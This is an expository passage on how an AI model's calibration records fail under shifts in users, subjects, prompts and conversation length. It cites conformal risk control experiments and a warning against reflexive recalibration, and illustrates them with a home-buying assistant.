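A change of users can invalidate a calibration record even if the model stays the same. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set a confidence cut-off meant to keep a model's error rate below 10% on the questions it answered. When half of the new questions were hard, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had an error rate above 10% in 47% of trials, compared with 11% of trials when the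 mix stayed the same. Separate cut-offs for each level of difficulty prevented this. An assistant whose record comes mostly from cautious first-time buyers could fail in the same way once property speculators start using it.

New subjects and new prompts also need fresh cases. When Salem and colleagues moved a cut-off for Llama 3.1 8B from one set of exam questions to another, the model could answer only 29% of them. With 25 cases from the new set, they could not certify any cut-off, because even 25 correct answers out of 25 only support an error rate below about 12%. With 500 cases, the model could safely answer 70%, about as many as if they had used the new set from the start. When they changed the prompt, recalibrating with examples of the new prompt restored the guarantee.

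Evidence from short conversations may not apply to long ones. Hu and colleagues cite research showing that models lose track of what users said in the middle of a conversation while their stated confidence stays high. If a buyer mentions fresh plaster early on and asks about the survey an hour later, the assistant's 2% estimate may no longer reflect the plaster.

When estimates stop matching outcomes, the designer should find out why before correcting anything. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk. One likely reason was that doctors had begun taking twelve tissue samples per biopsy instead of six, so they found more cancers. Anyone who knew that could predict where else the model would fail. If an assistant starts to underestimate defects because a new app compresses users' photographs,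 the designer should fix the app, since a general correction would overstate the risk for users who send sharp ones. If losses have fallen because buyers are heeding the warnings, the estimates need no correction.

An archive of past cases makes some of these checks easier. The designer can run a new model version or prompt on the same old photographs and compare the estimates with the known findings. For a new subject or a new group of users, the designer has to collect new outcomes. Until there are enough, the assistant should use a range or the base rate.
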